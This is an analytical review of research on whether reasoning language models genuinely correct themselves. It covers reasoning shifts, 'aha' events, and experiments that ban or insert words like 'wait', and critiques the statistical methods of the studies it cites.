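Comparing candidate answers detects only corrections made after the first answer. If a model working out 17 × 24 writes "17 × 20 is 350. Wait, 340", adds 68 and gives 408, it has caught an error, but the method records a correct first answer and no correction. The method also misses cases where a model abandons a failing approach before reaching any answer. In all eight models, between 59% and 85% of the tokens in the trace came before the first answer. Wei and colleagues found that checking words became more frequent before the first correct answer too, so some of the growth in reflection during training may occur there. Kang and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that reflection after an answer rarely changes it, but not the broader claim that reasoning models rarely correct themselves.

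A reflection that confirms the first answer may still be a good check. DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers were right 89% of the time, and a sound check should confirm a right answer. Performative checking would also confirm it, so the share of confirmatory reflections cannot distinguish the two. The two differ only when the answer is wrong, where a useful check should make a change more likely. In the fine-tuned models, the next candidate answer after a wrong one was right only about 5% of the time, which suggests that most of their reflections did not correct errors. However, that figure includes cases where the model simply repeated its answer, so it understates how often the models succeeded when they redid the work.

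## Judging changes of direction in the middle of a solution

In DeepSeek's aha passage, the model stopped partway through a solution and started again. Comparing candidate answers misses this kind of change. To judge it, a researcher has to find it in the trace and then work out whether it improved the solution. The second step is harder because models tend to change direction when a problem is difficult or an attempt is already going badly.

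### Defining a shift and an "aha" event

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked changes of direction in more than a million traces over the course of reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train instruction-tuned models on competition mathematics, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on each task for up to 1,000 steps, and a 7-billion Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion Llama 3.1 were trained only on mathematics, for 500 steps. Every 50 steps, they tested the model on a fixed set of problems, sampling eight responses to each problem at each of four temperatures from 0 to 0.7. At temperature 0 the eight responses should be nearly identical, so the number of independent traces is well below a million.

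The researchers counted a reasoning shift when a trace contained both a cue, such as "wait" or "contradiction", and a material revision, such as a rejected hypothesis or a new method. A program searched for the cues, and GPT-4o judged the revisions. Its labels matched the majority vote of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, but that is a small check on a model that can mislabel. The researchers told GPT-4o in the prompt that such shifts are rare and recorded "no shift" whenever it was unsure, so the counts are probably too low. The annotators' instructions also excluded small arithmetic fixes, so the label covers changes of approach but not cases where a model corrects 350 to 340 and carries on.

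D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserved the term "aha" for a stricter event, which they defined for one question at one checkpoint. It has three conditions:

1. **Earlier failure.** At every earlier checkpoint, the model's success rate on the question was below a threshold.
2. **Earlier stability.** At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces with a shift was below a second threshold.
3. **Performance gain.** At this checkpoint, the traces with a shift are right more often than the model's traces on that question overall, by more than a third threshold.

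The standard value for all three thresholds is one in eight. With eight responses per question, a single earlier success rules the question out at every later checkpoint. This suits a search for sudden insight, but it excludes useful corrections on questions the model could already solve occasionally. The third condition also fails automatically if none of the eight responses contains a shift. The 1.5-billion-parameter model shifted in 2.65% of its mathematics traces, and at that rate a set of eight contains at least one shift only about 19% of the time.

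Aha events were therefore very rare. In mathematics, the thresholds the researchers chose by search flagged at most 0.57% of question-checkpoint combinations. Two of their printed examples show how little evidence is enough to count as an aha event. In one, the model concludes that the minimum of an expression is infinite, decides that this can't be right, switches to an inequality between averages and gets the correct answer, 64. This was the only correct response of the eight and the only one with a shift, so it counts as a gain of 87.5 percentage points. In the other, the problem asks for a sum of absolute values of integers. The correct answer is 27, but the printed answer is −1/27. The event still counts as a success, apparently because of a scoring error.

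### Accuracy with and without a shift

Shifts of any kind appeared in 6.31% of all traces. On mathematics, the traces that contained one were much less accurate.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
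| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

The researchers looked for conditions under which shifts might help. Shifts did not become beneficial later in training. In mathematics, they were associated with lower accuracy at every temperature. On crosswords, they were associated with higher accuracy at low temperatures and lower accuracy at 0.7. The low-temperature result rests on few cases, though. At temperature 0, about 200 crossword traces contained a shift, and if the eight responses to each clue were identical, there were perhaps only 25 separate cases.

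D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Among the most uncertain fifth of mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without one. Among the remaining traces, the gap was 22.9 points. They conclude that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a mechanism for self-correction.

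That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the training changed the models little. The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 31% to 35%, the two larger models gained 5 and 8 points, and the Rush Hour model still solved almost nothing after training. These runs can't show what happens to shifts when reinforcement learning greatly improves a model. The starting models also rarely write reflective phrases. At temperature 0.7, only 1.2% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics traces contained any cue on the researchers' long list.

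The set-up also gave a change of approach little chance to succeed. The mathematics prompt limited responses to 750 tokens, whereas the reasoning models that Kang and colleagues tested often write thousands after their first answer. A model that abandons one method halfway may reach the limit before it finishes the next. The shifts were not wholly spontaneous either, since the mathematics prompt told the model to start again if it spotted an error, and the crossword prompt supplied the sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider".

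The researchers ran the same test on DeepSeek-R1, which should have been a better subject. They report that it shifted in about 5% of its MATH-500 traces, although their main text gives a range of 0% to 0.25% for the same test. R1 solved only about half of the problems, probably because of the token limit in the prompt. Kang and colleagues found that an updated R1 solved 90.6% of a mix that included much harder problems. The result is therefore weak evidence of how R1 behaves under normal conditions.

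### How difficulty distorts the comparison

Even for a well-trained model with room to reason, comparing all traces that contain a change of direction with all those that don't can mislead. Suppose a researcher collects 100 traces on easy questions and 100 on hard ones.

| Questions | Right, with a shift | Right, without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Hard | 24 of 60 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
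| All | 33 of 70 (47%) | 93 of 130 (71.5%) |

When easy and hard questions are pooled, traces with a shift score 24 points lower than traces without one. But the two groups score the same on easy questions, and traces with a shift score 10 points higher on hard ones. The pooled figure is misleading because 60 of the 70 traces with a shift come from hard questions, compared with 40 of the 130 without. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

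The headline comparison in *The Illusion of Insight* has the same flaw. Across the three tasks, the 1.5-billion model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. But about 83% of its shifts occurred in Rush Hour, where it almost never succeeded. If shifts had made no difference within any task, the pooled figures would still have been about 5.2% and 16.4%, so the mix of tasks accounts for about 11 points of the 14-point gap.

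In mathematics, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro corrected for difficulty with a regression that gives each question its own baseline. The penalty for a shift fell from 18.4 to 8.3 points for the 1.5-billion model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for the 7-billion model, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. Differences between questions explain more than half of the raw penalty for all three models. On crosswords, the apparent benefit of a shift shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3, which could easily be chance.

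Shifting may not cause the remaining penalty of 5 to 8 points either, because a bad start can both lower an attempt's accuracy and prompt the shift.

A sound comparison within questions therefore needs many responses to each question from the same checkpoint, under the same settings. Eight are too few for a rare behaviour. If 2.65% of responses contain a shift, a researcher would need about 380 responses per question to collect ten that do. Only questions that have responses both with and without a shift allow a comparison, so the researcher should report how many there were and calculate the difference within each one before averaging. The precautions for counting phrases, such as resampling whole questions and reporting cut-off responses separately, apply here too.

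The comparison should also control for how well the attempt was going. One way is to cut a trace just before the model changes direction and sample many continuations from that point. They all start from the same partial solution, and random sampling determines which ones open with a shift. If the continuations that shift succeed more often than those that don't, the shift probably helped. The success rate of those that don't shift also shows whether the original approach was failing. This method works only at points where the model sometimes shifts and sometimes carries on, and it takes much more compute than labelling finished traces.

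### Telling the model to reconsider

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried to cause a change of direction by querying the model again after it had answered, with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The repair and spoil rates below are calculated from their counts of changed answers.

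| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |

The smallest model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. It gained only because it had about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The 7-billion model did better, correcting wrong answers twice as often as it changed right ones to wrong, though the researchers tested it on a much smaller sample. Llama lost 4.19 points, which conflicts with the paper's general statement that triggered shifts "reliably improve performance".

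The design can't show that the cue caused the gains, because the paper reports no second query without the cue. A second query gives the model another attempt and another 750 tokens, and either could help a response that had been cut short. Three different cues gave similar results, which suggests that the exact wording mattered little. Other experiments insert a cue into the trace and use stricter controls.

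The researchers also propose using the cue only when the model is uncertain. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, accuracy rose 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth of responses and 5.8 points in the rest. But the uncertain group started at 19.7% accuracy, so it had more wrong answers to correct. In this large sample, uncertainty no longer predicted success on the second attempt once the researchers controlled for whether the first answer was right. It still did in a smaller test of the final checkpoint, where greater uncertainty more than doubled the odds of a right answer for all three cues. The larger models showed no such benefit.

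### Early and late backtracking

*The Illusion of Insight* treats every shift in a trace alike. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, looked at where in the trace the shifts occur. They used 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, labelled each line of the traces and scored its confidence that the line was a backtrack, meaning it retracted a conclusion, redid a derivation or abandoned an approach. They counted two or more backtracks as a cluster if each began within 500 words of the one before.

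The table gives their results for AIME 2024, counting lines with a score of at least 20 to 40.

| Measure | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 5,752 words | 14,898 words |
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 93–96% | almost 100% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Clusters of backtracks per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
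| Chance that a line in the last twentieth backtracks | 4–5% | 21–25% |

Correct traces started backtracking earlier, and wrong ones were still backtracking near the end. The same pattern appeared on AIME 2025. In all 12 combinations of model and problem set that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list, wrong traces were longer and contained more clusters, though the differences were small on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They infer that early, isolated repair is compatible with success, while late clusters are a sign of unstable reasoning.

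The first backtrack came earlier in correct traces partly because those traces were shorter. A trace that ends after 2,500 words can't have its first backtrack at 3,000. Dividing the medians suggests that, relative to length, wrong traces backtracked earlier, about a fifth of the way through compared with a third for correct ones. These figures also pool all the problems, so easy ones probably supply many of the short, correct traces. Backtracking near the end may be a consequence of failure rather than its cause, because a model stops once it settles on an answer and keeps revising while it has none.

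Another of their experiments tests whether backtracking gives early warning of failure. They trained a rule to predict failure from the opening part of a trace, including its clusters of backtracks, and discarded the traces it flagged. On AIME 2024, discarding nothing gave 73.2% accuracy. After 2,000 words, the rule discarded 21.7% of the traces and the rest were 73.5% accurate, so the discarded traces were about as good as the ones it kept. Stopping all unfinished traces at that point would have left a set with only 10.0% accuracy. After 5,000 words, the rule discarded 64.6% and the rest were 68.2% accurate. It improved on discarding nothing by several points only at 12,000 words, where it reached 79.4%, slightly less than the 80.6% from dropping every longer trace. Backtracking early in a trace is therefore a weak predictor of whether the attempt will succeed.

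The labels add further uncertainty, because Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had no human labels to check them against. Their 100 responses per problem would suit a comparison of responses to the same problem, which would be more convincing if an independent model scored the traces.

### Reaching the first mistake

Backtracking can repair a solution only if the model returns to the error that spoiled it. *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") groups the errors in a reasoning trace into trees. An error that doesn't follow from an earlier one is a root, and the errors it leads to are its branches. A strong language model located the errors in each trace, and another scored which earlier error had probably caused each later one. When the experimenters corrected a branch, its root kept producing new errors, but correcting the root made new errors appear much more slowly, even if the root had already produced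 some.

The model's own reflection removed few of these errors, and it weakened from one solution to the next within a trace. Between Qwen3-8B's first and last solutions, the number of reflections fell by 62.5%. The score for whether the model finished its reflections fell by 68.2%, and the score for how deep an error they uncovered fell by 82.1%. Some of the drop in the number of reflections could come from shorter solutions, because the count isn't adjusted for length. The other two measures depend less directly on length, but they rely on a model's judgement of quality.

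The experimenters then told the model that it had made an error, using only errors from the first fifth of the trace. During the first solution, the model fixed the error 67.1% of the time. In 32.4% of cases, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake, which they call fake correction. During later solutions, 64.2% of responses were fake corrections, 31.1% were refusals, and only about 5% were real corrections. The model therefore seldom repaired an early mistake after building a whole solution on it. Part of this decline could come from the choice of questions, because models may write later solutions mainly on questions they find hard, where errors are harder to fix.

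*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, July 2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that the value of long reasoning with many retries depends on conditions, whereas these results seem to suggest that it is wasteful. The paper models a solution as a chain of *n* steps, each with a limited number of possible continuations. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, so independent attempts soon become impractical as solutions get longer. At 80% per step, the chance of success is about 1 in 87 for a 20-step solution and 1 in 650,000 for a 60-step one.

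In their model, a failed attempt stays in the text, and reflection marks one of its steps as invalid. Each mark makes the model less likely to take that step again:

score of a step = original score − *η* × number of times reflection has marked it

The score is a logit, which the model converts into a probability, and one mark lowers the score by *η*. This multiplies the step's odds by *e*^(−*η*), so *η* = 1.4 cuts them to about a quarter.

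Ruling out a solution's first wrong step excludes every solution that begins the same way, while ruling out the complete solution excludes only that one. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection finds the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to *n* times the number of options per step, instead of exponentially. The model doesn't have to find that step immediately, and may have to repeat the mistake several times first.

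Suppose wrong paths keep branching, and reflection rejects only steps in the second half of a solution until it has eliminated all of them. For a problem with *n* steps, the chance of a correct first step then stays the same for the first 2^(*n*/2) attempts, which is about 1,000 for a 20-step problem. During those attempts, the model would do no better than if it started afresh each time. The paper also shows that reflection can do harm by endorsing a wrong step, which makes a correct solution less likely. This formalizes a pattern that often occurs in real traces, where reflection confirms a wrong answer.

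"Late" means different things in the theory and in *The Shape of Overthinking*. Wolf and colleagues consider which step a reflection goes back to, while Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi record when the backtracking happens. If a model writes "wait" near the end and correctly traces its error to the first step, the reflection is useful under the theory but a bad sign under a measure of timing. The correction experiment in *FoE* is more relevant to the theory because it tests whether the model repairs early mistakes. The low correction rate in later solutions suggests that the condition for efficient search often fails there.

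The theory also assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has marked as invalid. Wolf and colleagues report that current reasoning models do return to such steps, and that this accounts for many of their failures. These returns could produce the late clusters of backtracking in wrong traces.

Their own tests on real models are small. They cut traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 about every 1,000 tokens and sampled continuations from each cut to estimate the chance of a right answer from there. This chance generally rose in uneven steps in traces that ended correctly, while it stayed low and fluctuated in traces that failed. Most self-corrections in successful traces changed the chance only slightly, some lowered it and a few raised it a lot. The gains are probably overstated because they measured corrections only in successful traces, but the method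 does measure whether a right answer was more likely after a change of direction than before it. It can therefore detect a rare correction that greatly improves the odds, which an average over all shifts could hide.

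## Deleting or inserting the phrases

Traces in which a model changes direction tend to come from harder questions and worse attempts, so comparing them with other traces can't isolate the phrases' effect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by blocking "wait" and similar words, or inserting one, and comparing the results with the same model's normal answers to the same questions. But a model can write these words without checking its work, or check without writing them, so an effect of the words is not necessarily an effect of checking.

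### How a ban works

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, the score that the software converts into a probability:

probability of a token = *e*^(its score) / sum of *e*^(score) over all tokens

To ban a token without changing the model's parameters, the software sets the token's score to minus infinity or a large negative number just before this calculation. The token's probability drops to zero or close to it, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens all rise by the same factor.

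Suppose a model's next word has a 60% chance of being "Wait", 20% of being "But", 15% of being "So" and 5% of being "Therefore". If the experimenter bans "Wait", the probability of "But" rises to 50%, so half the time the model may express the same doubt in another word. If "But" is banned too, "So" rises to 75% and the model will usually continue its reasoning. The result therefore depends on which words the experimenter bans, since a short list leaves synonyms available and a long one also removes words the model uses for other purposes.

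Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, drew their list of banned words from those that the reasoning model QwQ-32B used most often to open paragraphs or steps. The 17 words include "wait", "hmm" and "verify", but also "now", "other" and "any". They banned every token that contained one of these words, except for unreasonable matches that they removed by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used a longer list that includes "I", "we" and "Let", all common in ordinary mathematical writing. When a word consists of several tokens, their software blocks the last one after the model has written the others.

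### Accuracy and length without the words

Wang and colleagues call their method NoWait. The table shows accuracy before and after the ban for three models trained with reinforcement learning, with the change in response length in brackets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
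| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and never fell by more than 2.3 points. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so over five runs a difference of 2 points is three answers out of 150. The researchers counted a response as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing its reasoning, so some of the gains may come from responses that would otherwise have reached that limit.

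The models kept checking their work when the reflective phrases were banned. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B without the phrases still noticed and discarded a false root, then tested its solution in both original equations. With the phrases, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. If a ban does not lower accuracy, it therefore shows that the models don't need the phrases, but it doesn't show that they don't need to check, since they can still do so without them.

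The ban reduced accuracy more on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking did worse on all four image benchmarks, by an average of 3.4 points, while its responses shrank by about half. On EMMA-mini, it fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. The paper's claim that NoWait works "without compromising model utility" is therefore too strong.

In the same month, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, banned eight words and phrases in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on R1's traces. The model's responses became about 30% shorter. The paper gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks as 43.9 before the ban and 44.0 after it, although the six scores it lists average 41.5 and 40.9. Either way, the average changed by less than one point.

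Ding and colleagues found twice as many reflective words in this model's wrong responses as in its right ones, which they took as a sign that the words might be harmful. But harder problems could produce the same pattern by leading to both more reflective words and more errors. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that the number of reflective words rises with problem complexity in two other model families, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Thinking.

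Ding and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens and attributed 86% of failures to excessive reflection or to responses being cut off. When they banned the words, the figure fell to 37%. Accuracy hardly changed, so if these are shares of all failures, most of the responses that the ban kept from running too long must have ended in a wrong answer instead.

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on two models fine-tuned on R1's traces. They tested two mathematics sets and two broader ones, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) and MMLU-Pro (academic questions). They also tried a gentler method, prompting the models to write formally and avoid the listed words. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt.

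| Model and test | Normal | Words banned | Told to avoid the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 28.5% | 33.1% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 32.7% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 23.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 87.7% |

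The ban raised accuracy in five of the eight cases, but the length limit makes the gains hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 21.6% of AIME 2024, whereas Kang and colleagues measured 52.1% for the same model. The limit probably cut off many responses, so any change that shortens them can raise the score.

Yu and colleagues also report that the benefit grows with the number of attempts. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had 16 attempts at each BIG-Bench Hard question, telling it to avoid the words raised the chance of at least one right answer from 64.5% to 81.3%. But many of these questions have only a few possible answers, so a model whose attempts vary more, or finish more often, will get the right one by luck more often.

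As a control, they banned ordinary words instead, some chosen at random and some matched to the reflective words in frequency. Accuracy was lower than when they banned the reflective words, and they take this as evidence that the effect is specific to reflection. But the ordinary words included "first", "total", "value" and "result", which a model needs for mathematics. The control therefore shows little more than that a model can do without reflective words more easily than these.

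### Checking without the words

Yu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, label responses as reflective or not. With the words banned, the 7-billion-parameter model still reflected in most settings. In one GSM8K response, a model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", which contains none of the banned words, then reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350.

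The instruction to avoid the words made some of them, including "wait", more common on MMLU-Pro, so a prompt is not a reliable substitute for a ban. On GSM8K, the instruction removed reflection from many of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective responses, whereas the ban left almost all of them reflective. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points with the instruction and by 1.7 with the ban. These results would be expected if checking mattered more than the words, but the instruction also changed the model's style, and a single model labeled the responses as reflective or not.

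### Reinforcement learning or distillation

Wang and colleagues found that banning reflective phrases hurt some models much more than others. Qwen3-32B, which they describe as trained by RL, scored about the same. Three smaller Qwen3 models, which they describe as distilled (trained on another model's traces), lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They suggest that imitation makes a model dependent on the form of the traces it learned from, so removing the phrases disrupts its reasoning.

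The distinction between "distilled" and RL models is less clear than this explanation requires. Kou and colleagues list two of the "distilled" models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, as trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also list QwQ-32B, one of the RL models, among those fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The three models that lost accuracy are also smaller than the one that didn't, so size could explain the difference.

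The clearly distilled models in the other two studies did not collapse either. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues tested lost 1.7 points on AIME 2024 and 1.6 on AIME 2025. However, the tighter length limits in those studies would have hidden some of the benefit of long checking. Wang and colleagues allowed four times as many tokens as Ding and colleagues, so a distilled model that could write reflective phrases had more room to recover from a mistake.

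A fair comparison needs models of the same size, built from the same base and given the same generous limit. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 family is suitable because its developers released both a zero-RL version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning on traces. Both write "wait" often, so banning the word would affect both.

### Forcing the model to continue

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues instead added a word. They extended a model's reasoning by appending "Wait" where it would have stopped, a technique called budget forcing. Ding and colleagues cite this as evidence that words such as "wait" can prolong reasoning.

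Any gain in accuracy could come from the extra computation or the fresh start, as with the second query in *The Illusion of Insight*. The software inserts the word whether the answer is right or wrong, so a gain doesn't show that the model would have noticed the error itself. To isolate the effect of the inserted word, an experimenter would have to append a neutral opener such as "Next," at the same point and allow the same number of extra tokens. Giving the model a fresh attempt of equal length would show whether continuing is better than starting over.

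Adding a word such as "Wait" can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so it matters how often this happens as well as how often the word leads to a correction. Essential AI's researchers obtained their gains from appending "Wait," to solutions that were all flawed, so there were no right answers that it could have made wrong.

Kou and colleagues took 300 partial solutions that ended with a correct step, at points where the model had originally carried on, and inserted different openers. A language model then judged whether the next few sentences revised the step. In the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model, revisions followed "Wait," in 20.8% of continuations, "Hold on," in 21.3% and "Next," in 5.5%. In the base model, the figures were 11.7%, 13.3% and 5.0%. "Wait" and "Hold on" thus seem to prompt revision even when the step is correct, and to do so more strongly after reinforcement learning.

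The researchers call this test inconclusive. The judge agreed poorly with human labels (kappa of 0.3), and a second judge put the gap between "Wait," and "Next," at 5.4 points, about a third of the first judge's figure.

Inserting one "wait" can also make the model more likely to write another. Ding and colleagues added one "wait" to each of 100 responses that had none, and the model's probability of writing "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. If that probability started at 0.01%, it would still reach only 1%, so one insertion doesn't necessarily start a loop. But the added word can affect the text well beyond the first check.

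The choice of reflective word seems to matter little. *Believe Your Model* (2026) describes a method that inserts one wherever the model's confidence drops sharply. Over five benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 67.1% with "wait", 66.9% with "Wait", 66.8% with "Hmm" and 66.9% with "Alternatively". Changing "wait" to "Wait" raised accuracy from 82.9% to 85.5% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 75.1% to 73.8% on AIME 2025. A capital letter is unlikely to have opposite effects on two similar competitions, so differences of this size are probably noise. The comparison includes no run without an insertion, so it can't show whether adding any of these words helped.

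### Choosing when to allow the words

A ban on reflective phrases applies to the whole trace, but they may be useful at some points and wasteful at others. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through the trace and finds that many uses of "wait" occur near a sudden jump in that probability. It labels those before the jump "rethink" and those after it "recall". A rethink may open a new line of argument, as in "Wait, but in this case". After a recall, the model usually double-checks a solution it has already reached.

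If only the rethinks help, banning every "wait" could lose some correct answers and spare others pointless checking, with little change in average accuracy. Banning the word only before the jump, and then only after it, would test this. The labels depend on position, though, not on what the sentence does, so "Wait, that's interesting. So" counts as a rethink even though it continues the same line of thought.

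Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning to determine when reflective words are useful. For each question, their version of GRPO samples four normal responses and four in which the words are banned. It doubles the credit for successful responses under the ban. If at least one response succeeds under the ban, the reflective words in successful normal responses get no credit, and those in failed normal responses get a double penalty.

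On the paper's averages, this raised the score from 43.9 to 47.9, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 46.6, so most of the gain didn't depend on controlling the words. The new method shortened responses by 15%, compared with 6% for ordinary GRPO. But it scored lower than ordinary GRPO on AIME 2025, at 21.7% against 23.2%, so its advantage in accuracy is uncertain.

Other 2026 methods adjust reflective words while the model is writing. CyclicReflex puts them on a cyclical schedule, and PathCal calibrates them to the state of the reasoning. Kou and colleagues tested a simpler rule on four models, blocking "wait" after steps where the model was confident. It failed the criteria they had set in advance. Tests of any such method should include a control that allows the same number of reflective words at random points, because a gain over normal generation could come just from having fewer of them.

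### Telling a model to reflect on an open-ended task

A second attempt at a mathematics problem can succeed simply by reaching the one right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a task with fixed rules and many acceptable answers. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question had to invite an obvious wrong answer, have one right answer and not copy a published item. In the best-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5.

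In each session, a model supplied four questions, and three language models judged them. The model then had to explain why the rejected questions had failed, write advice for itself, and use that advice to replace those questions. In a comparison condition, the model replaced the rejected questions without any advice.

The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1% after reflection. It could not have fallen, because the models kept their valid questions and replaced only the rejected ones. When models had to invent questions, 17.2% of the first attempts were valid. The final share of 28.1% implies that about 13% of the replacements were valid, so the models did no better after reflecting. When models could adapt existing trick questions, 28.9% of the first attempts and about 44% of the replacements were valid. The success rate did improve in this case, though being told which questions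 had failed may have helped.

Two of the three kinds of written advice did about as well as plain retrying, and the third, an explanation of the failure, did only slightly better. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more than the others.

When a replacement failed, it failed in the same way as before in 484 of 567 cases (85.4%). A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced 74.7%, so the excess is about 11 points. In one case, o4-mini chose the riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, stating that it was not part of the test, although it is one of the test's original questions. On the second attempt, the model defended this choice and submitted the riddle again.

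The language models that judged the questions agreed only moderately with human judges (kappa 0.54), and all eight tested models now have stronger successors. The design still has an advantage over forcing a "Wait" on mathematics problems, because it records whether the second attempt fixes the fault the model has just described. A model can pass this test without writing "wait", and o4-mini failed it even though it explained the rule it was breaking.

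## Planting errors and altering the checking steps

An experimenter can plant an error in the solution so far and see whether the model reacts, or alter a written step, such as a check, and measure whether the answer changes. These tests are stronger than banning or inserting "wait" because they change the reasoning itself. Changing the word alone can't show whether the model was checking anything.

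### Whether "wait" follows an error

Kou and colleagues built pairs of partial solutions, one with only correct steps and the other identical except for a single arithmetic error. They had a model continue both and recorded whether a reflection marker appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate is the share of flawed texts followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct texts followed by one.

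A high hit rate means little by itself, because a model that wrote "wait" after every step would hit every error. Kou and colleagues therefore borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 if the word is equally common after right and wrong steps, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion, *c*, is positive if the model uses the word sparingly and negative if the model uses it freely.

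The table gives the results for "wait" alone in OLMo-3 RL-Zero, whose base model already wrote the word often.

| Measure | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.46 | 0.01 |

For the base model, z(47.1%) is −0.073 and z(19.9%) is −0.845. Their difference is the sensitivity, 0.77, and the negative of half their sum is the criterion, 0.46. For the final model, the two z values are about 0.63 and −0.66.

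Reinforcement learning thus made "wait" a better signal of an error and also made the model more prone to write it. If the model had only become more prone to write "wait" and its sensitivity had stayed at 0.77, a false-alarm rate of 25.4% would imply a hit rate of about 54%. The hit rate reached 73.7%, so most of the increase came from better discrimination.

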